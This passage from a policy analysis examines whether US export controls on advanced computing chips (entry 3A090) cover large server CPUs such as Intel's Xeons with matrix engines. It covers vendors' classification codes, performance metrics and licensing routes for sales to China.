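The presumption is much more likely to cover large CPUs than BIS's 2023 guidance to foundries was. Under that guidance, known as Red Flag 19, a foundry had to investigate further if a product would contain both high-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators usually have, and more than 50 billion transistors.

Very few CPUs have high-bandwidth memory, so CSET warned in 2024 that the red flag, which depends on it, would be much less effective for CPUs. A Chinese company could order a CPU with a powerful matrix engine and ordinary memory, and the design would not trigger the red flag however many transistors it had. CSET recommended a separate red flag that did not depend on high-bandwidth memory.

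The 2025 presumption largely fills that gap, because it applies to advanced logic chips with or without such memory. BIS introduced it for other reasons, including its finding that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds. Nothing in its explanation suggests it had CPUs specifically in mind.

### Arguments over an explicit exclusion

BIS could resolve the uncertainty by adding a sentence to 3A090 that includes or excludes CPUs. CSET set out the trade-offs in 2024 without recommending either option. CSET discloses that two of its analysts, Feldgoise and Dohmen, also consult for the law firm Covington & Burling on semiconductor policy.

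The case for keeping controls on CPUs is that they can run AI models. Excluding them would give Chinese companies more chips for inference. CSET adds that if those companies moved some inference to CPUs, they could use more of their scarce accelerators to develop new models. How much this would help them depends on how well CPUs can replace accelerators in practice, and Yang and colleagues found a Xeon competitive only at small and moderate batch sizes.

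The main argument for an exclusion is commercial. CSET expects even narrow controls to make Chinese buyers fear losing access to US processors in general, and to push them towards domestic suppliers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. High-end Xeons account for only part of that revenue, but buyers who lost confidence in Intel might stop buying its other processors too.

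China has since shown that it can obtain a very powerful CPU of its own, the LX2, which outscores even the 6980P at its all-core boost. This weakens the claim that controls on US CPUs would deny China the capability. But the LX2's manufacturer is unknown, so the chip does not show that Chinese suppliers could replace Xeons across thousands of ordinary data centres.

Vendors could also keep selling in China by disabling part of the chip. Intel previously disabled a vector extension in its 2021 Alder Lake desktop processors, first through microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor, and later physically. A 6980P with AMX permanently disabled would have a TPP of about 839 at its all-core boost, roughly half the lowest threshold, and would still run databases and websites as before.

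This weakens the commercial argument for an exclusion. A control on CPUs would in effect restrict their matrix engines, so customers who don't run AI on their CPUs would lose very little. If many Chinese customers buy Xeons specifically for AMX, the case for an exclusion and the security argument against it are both stronger.

The industry's position on CPUs is hard to determine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised the comments on its 2022 rule without naming the commenters, so the summary doesn't show whether Intel, AMD or the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US trade body, asked for a CPU exclusion. Some commenters warned that the controls would benefit Chinese suppliers or lead foreign companies to design US parts out of their products. These warnings would apply to CPUs, but BIS reports them as comments on the rule in general. BIS replied that it takes such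 effects into account but that they cannot stop it from protecting national security.

An exclusion would also need a definition of a CPU, and the line between CPUs and accelerators is unclear. CSET's list of CPUs includes Tesla's D1, which is closer to an accelerator. If BIS exempted anything a vendor called a CPU, a designer could add general-purpose cores to an accelerator and sell it as a CPU.

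A performance limit would reduce this risk. If BIS applied the 4800 limit it already uses for chips outside data centres, the 8592+ would be exempt at any advertised clock speed. The 6980P would be exempt at its base clock and controlled at its all-core boost, so BIS would still have to decide which clock speed counts.

If BIS keeps CPUs under the controls, CSET suggests that it also check whether its rules cover licences for CPU instruction sets and core designs. Designers of AI chips mostly create their own instruction sets, while CPU designers almost always license theirs, or whole core designs, from Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of RISC-V, an open instruction set. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a controlled CPU might still be able to license a similar core and build its own.

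## How vendors classify their CPUs and what a controlled classification would require

BIS has not said publicly whether 3A090 covers CPUs, but Intel must classify every processor it exports, and it publishes the classification numbers on its product pages. It lists its largest Xeons under 5A992.c, an entry for mass-market encryption products. Ordinary sales to China under that entry need no licence.

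### Why a Xeon counts as an encryption product

Server processors have circuits for encrypting data. Intel's specifications for the 6980E+, a current Xeon built from efficiency cores, list instructions for AES, a common encryption method, and a feature that encrypts main memory. The main export-control entry for encryption, 5A002, covers computers and their components if they can keep data confidential with a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. AES keys have at least 128 bits, so a Xeon meets that criterion.

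A product moves from 5A002 to the less restrictive entry 5A992.c once the vendor or BIS classifies it as mass-market. That classification depends on how the product is sold, so the Intel 6980P's recommended price of $13,955 doesn't disqualify it. Products in 5A992.c face only anti-terrorism controls, which don't apply to China. The seller still has to check for restricted buyers and for military uses under section 744.17.

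Intel used this code long before it built matrix engines. Its *Encryption Classification Report 5A992-5D992* (2018) lists ordinary Core i5 and i7 desktop processors under it. The code therefore reflects a processor's encryption features and indicates little about its AI performance.

The encryption entry also has two paragraphs for faster products:

- 5A992.z.1 covers mass-market encryption products that also meet the performance parameters in 3A090.a or 4A090.a;
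- 5A992.z.2 covers those that meet the parameters in 3A090.b or 4A090.b.

A Xeon that crossed the thresholds would normally move to one of these paragraphs and keep an encryption number. This wording slightly strengthens the case for covering CPUs, because BIS refers here to performance parameters, and a list of chip types is not a performance parameter. An exporter could still cite the note about chips "excluded" from 3A090, although that note is probably a drafting mistake.

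### The codes Intel publishes

The four Xeons in this table all have AMX. The last row is an accelerator for AI and supercomputing.

| Product | Classification | CCATS field |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon Platinum 8480+ | 5A992C | G180729 |
| Xeon Platinum 8592+ | 5A992.C | 740.17B1 |
| Xeon 6979P | 5A992.C | 740.17B1 |
| Xeon 6980P | 5A992.C | 740.17B1 |
| Data Center GPU Max 1550 | 5A992ZA1 | G157815L2 |

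Intel uses a different code, ZA1, for both the Max 1550 and the smaller Max 1100. The Z almost certainly refers to the .z paragraphs, and the A may refer to the upper tier. Intel's export compliance page explains several suffixes, including "c" for approved mass-market products, but not ZA1. The list may be older than the .z paragraphs, because it cites section 742.15 for mass-market approval, and that approval now comes under section 740.17. When a user, Ali_Wahid77, asked about the code on Intel's forum, an Intel representative replied with links to general instructions and an email address.

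Intel launched the Max 1550 in early 2023, several months before BIS created the .z paragraphs in its October 2023 rule, so Intel must have changed the GPU's classification after that rule. The 6980P went on sale almost a year after the rule, and Intel still classified it under 5A992.c.

### Who made the classification

BIS tracks official classification requests in a system called CCATS, and a number such as G180729 normally identifies one request. Intel gives that number for the 8480+, so BIS has probably reviewed the chip or its product family.

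For the 8592+ and the 6979P, Intel instead gives 740.17B1, which looks like a reference to section 740.17(b)(1). That section lets companies classify many encryption products themselves. Intel therefore probably chose the code for these newer chips without a BIS ruling on each one, although it may have asked BIS separately about the 3A090 thresholds.

Even the CCATS number for the 8480+ is weak evidence of how BIS treats CPUs. The i5 and i7 models in Intel's 2018 list share one CCATS number, which suggests one review can cover a family with similar encryption. The 8480+ has 56 cores and a 2.0 GHz base clock, which give it a TPP of 1,835. It launched in January 2023, when the only performance threshold was 4800, so a classification from that time would not have covered the current lower tier.

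### What the codes reveal about Intel's reasoning

Intel's stated policy is to provide only the classification and CCATS information, so it doesn't publish a TPP or explain the classification. Several lines of reasoning could lead to the same codes, though the codes for some chips narrow the possibilities more than others.

The 8592+'s 5A992.c classification is very weak evidence of whether Intel believes the rule covers CPUs. The chip is outside 3A090 at its base clock and up to about 2.33 GHz, so if AMX work keeps it below that speed, Intel could believe the rule covers CPUs and still classify it this way.

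The 6980P is harder to explain that way. It is already in the lower tier at its 2.0 GHz base clock and, counting all five dies, leaves the tier only below about 1.74 GHz. The 6979P has a base clock of 2.1 GHz and leaves the tier only below about 1.85 GHz. If Intel thinks CPUs are covered, it must be using a clock speed well below the advertised base for both.

Intel may have used the 6980P's AMX base clock in its calculation, since the estimated value would put the chip outside the thresholds. But the base clock is a guaranteed minimum speed, which is hard to reconcile with a formula based on the theoretical maximum. It seems more likely that Intel reads 3A090 as excluding CPUs, or that BIS has privately told Intel that it does. Intel could also have applied its usual processor code without doing the calculation, but that would be surprising because it had recently reclassified its GPUs.

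Classification codes for other vendors' CPUs would not help much in determining whether the rule covers CPUs. The EPYC 9965 and NVIDIA's Grace and Vera are below 1600 at any realistic clock speed, so their vendors would reach the same result either way. A Xeon sold only in China with AMX disabled would be better evidence, because Intel would have little other reason to make one.

Intel calls its classifications "strictly a recommendation" and leaves each importer or exporter to determine the correct one. A server maker that ships 6980Ps to China under 5A992.c therefore has to satisfy itself that the classification is correct, although Intel hasn't published its reasoning.

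### Why vendors' APP values don't help

Intel and AMD publish Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) values for their processors, but not TPP values. Intel last revised its Xeon document in September 2026. AMD first published its EPYC document in April 2026, more than two years after BIS adopted TPP.

AMD has little need to publish TPP, since none of the chips in its document is likely to reach 1600. Intel's omission of TPP matters more, because outsiders have to estimate it from core counts, clock speeds and the AMX rate.

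APP counts floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, as the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it. It is tempting to reverse the 0.3 weighting for ordinary CPUs and multiply by the bit length:

Estimated TPP = APP ÷ 0.3 × 64

For the EPYC 9965, this gives 5.391 ÷ 0.3 × 64 = 1,150. The result is correct for the clock speed AMD appears to have used, because a Zen 5 core scores the same in 64-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

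The method fails for a Xeon with AMX. The matrix engine doesn't handle 64-bit numbers, so APP ignores it completely:

| | EPYC 9965 at about 2.92 GHz | Xeon 6980P at 2.0 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit operations per second | 18.0 trillion | 8.2 trillion |
| APP | 5.391 | 2.46 |
| TPP estimated from APP | 1,150 | 524 |
| TPP calculated directly | 1,150 | 4,194 |

The Xeon figures assume two 512-bit vector units per core. The two metrics rank the processors in opposite order. Even with all 128 cores running at the single-core maximum of 3.9 GHz, the 6980P would have an APP of 4.79, below AMD's figure for the 9965.

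APP can also be too high for this purpose because it counts additions outside multiply-accumulates. Separate adders could therefore raise a core's APP without raising its TPP. AMD doesn't seem to include such additions, because its APP for the 96-core EPYC 9654 matches the output of the multiply-add units alone at 3.7 GHz.

The published values need checking too. AMD lists the 16-core EPYC 7302 at 1.0445 and the 64-core EPYC 7742 at 0.5146. The larger value is exactly what 64 cores would produce at 3.4 GHz, the 7742's maximum boost, so some rows in that table are probably misaligned.

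### Selling a lower-tier CPU to China

If the rule covers CPUs, the 8592+ at its all-core boost and the 6980P at its base clock would both be in 5A992.z.2. An exporter could then sell them to China under License Exception NAC, subject to a procedure that the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in 2024:

1. The exporter obtains a written purchase order.
2. It notifies BIS online, giving the chip's TPP, performance density and a document showing its intended market.
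3. BIS has 25 calendar days to decide whether the sale needs a licence.
4. If BIS raises no objection, its tracking system issues a confirmation number, which the exporter includes in its export filing.

The waiting period can be longer than 25 days because BIS pauses the count if the government runs out of funding, a disaster disrupts its work, or its computer system fails for several days.

In step 2, a Xeon exporter would have to choose a clock speed and a die area and give BIS the results. A company that listed a 6980P at 2.0 GHz would be claiming that the chip belongs in the lower tier, and BIS could disagree and require a licence.

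One notification can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the value and quantity the exporter states. Those amounts can be estimates, but each shipment needs its own purchase order. This works well for a cloud company that orders thousands of processors, but less well for a distributor that stocks CPUs for customers it hasn't found yet.

A companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers transfers within China, including resale, without another notification, although the seller generally still needs a purchase order.

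Neither exception is available if the sale needs a licence because of a restricted buyer or a prohibited end use, including military uses of fast microprocessors under section 744.17. If BIS rejects a notification, the exporter has to apply for a licence. The January 2026 review policy covers both lower-tier and upper-tier chips.

### Selling an upper-tier CPU to China

If its performance were calculated at the all-core boost frequency, the 6980P would fall under 5A992.z.1. The current entry allows licence exception NAC only for 5A992.z.2, so the exporter would need a licence.

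The 6980P is well within both performance limits for the case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026. Its TPP is 6,711, and the limit is 21,000. Its twelve memory channels, at 8,800 million transfers a second, provide about 845 gigabytes a second, and the limit is 6,500. Ordinary memory modules count towards the bandwidth limit, so it applies even to CPUs without high-bandwidth memory.

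BIS designed the policy around AI accelerators and names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Several of its conditions would be awkward to apply to a general-purpose processor.

BIS says the policy covers chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. The 6980P was on sale by then. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027, so it would probably face a presumption of denial whatever its score.

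**Shipping route.** The more favourable policy covers only exports from the United States, where the required laboratory test must also take place. BIS still presumes it will deny applications to ship from other countries. Processors that Intel packages in Asia therefore could not go straight from there to a Chinese customer under this policy.

**Sales limits.** For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau can't exceed half the total TPP shipped to US customers. Because Intel sells so much in China, this limit could restrict a popular Xeon. The applicant must also show that Chinese orders won't delay US orders or use foundry capacity needed for US customers.

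If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. The list must also include users elsewhere whose parent companies are based in those countries. A cloud provider that trains models on H200s might have a few dozen such users, while one that hosts websites and databases on Xeons could have many thousands, most of whom never use the matrix engine.

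Clock speed also matters in the laboratory test, because the chip's TPP must not exceed the figure in the application. The applicant must also state the chip's peak power consumption at its maximum TPP. For a Xeon, both figures depend on how fast the cores can run with every AMX unit busy. An applicant that used a low clock speed to calculate TPP would have to explain why the chip ran faster in the test, if it did.

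BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. That estimate would fit a market with a few large accelerator orders, but Intel sells Xeons to many more customers. Requiring a licence for each of those sales could bring in far more applications than BIS expected.

### Chinese-owned buyers in other countries

Classification would also affect sales outside China, because the licence requirement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated in May 2026, covers Chinese-headquartered buyers. The requirement extends to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in China, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

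BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. It later moved the part covering upper-tier products into a worldwide licence requirement, then said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. Some exporters asked whether the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers had lapsed too, and BIS said it had not.

The case-by-case policy doesn't extend to these buyers. If the 6980P is an upper-tier product, a Chinese cloud company would have a better chance of getting it for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, where BIS presumes it will deny a licence. For a lower-tier chip, the exporter could use License Exception NAC for either data centre.

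| Classification | Sale to China | Sale to a Chinese-owned buyer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5A992.c | No licence for ordinary civilian sales | No licence for ordinary civilian sales |
| 5A992.z.2, lower tier | NAC notification, or a licence if BIS rejects it | NAC notification, or a licence if BIS rejects it |
| 5A992.z.1, upper tier, data-centre chip | Licence, case by case if the chip and application meet the conditions | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

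BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing upper-tier products they already had, until further notice. If BIS later announced that CPUs were covered, Chinese-owned operators abroad would presumably want the same assurance for Xeons they had bought as ordinary processors.

### Servers containing a controlled CPU

Most large CPUs reach their final users inside servers, which have their own classification. An ordinary server normally falls under 4A994, which covers computers with an APP of at least 0.0128. A single EPYC 9965 has about 420 times that APP. Like 5A992.c, 4A994 is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so an ordinary civilian sale to China doesn't need a licence.

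A server usually falls outside 5A002, the main encryption entry, because BIS exempts general-purpose servers whose encryption uses published or commercial standards and is built into a mass-market CPU. A server with additional encryption features may need a separate analysis.

A single chip that meets the limits in 3A090 moves a server to 4A090, and the tier of the server follows the tier of the chip:

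| CPU in the server | Server classification if CPUs are covered |
|---|---|
| EPYC 9965 | 4A994 |
| Xeon 8592+ at base clock | 4A994 |
| Xeon 8592+ at all-core boost | 4A090.b |
| Xeon 6980P at base clock | 4A090.b |
| Xeon 6980P at all-core boost | 4A090.a |

Adding a second identical processor wouldn't change any of these results. A very large computer could also exceed the APP limit in 4A003. It would then fall under 4A003.z and keep that entry's national security controls as well.

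The licensing requirements for a server are broadly the same as for the chip alone. An exporter could notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under licence exception NAC for a 4A090.b server, but would need a licence for a data-centre server in 4A090.a. The 4A090 entry lists NAC as available without separating the tiers, so an exporter also has to read the exception's terms. BIS confirmed in its June 2026 FAQ that the guidance on Chinese-owned buyers covers products containing upper-tier chips as well as the chips themselves.

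The CPU's status rarely matters for AI servers. A server with eight Nvidia B200s is in 4A090.a because of the accelerators, whichever CPU it uses. The uncertainty mainly affects servers without accelerators, which companies buy in large numbers for ordinary work.

It also affects motherboards with a processor already installed, because 4A090 covers electronic assemblies and components as well as complete computers. A server shipped with empty sockets contains no controlled CPU, so it wouldn't fall under 4A090 on that basis. Whoever exported the processors for those sockets would have to classify them separately.
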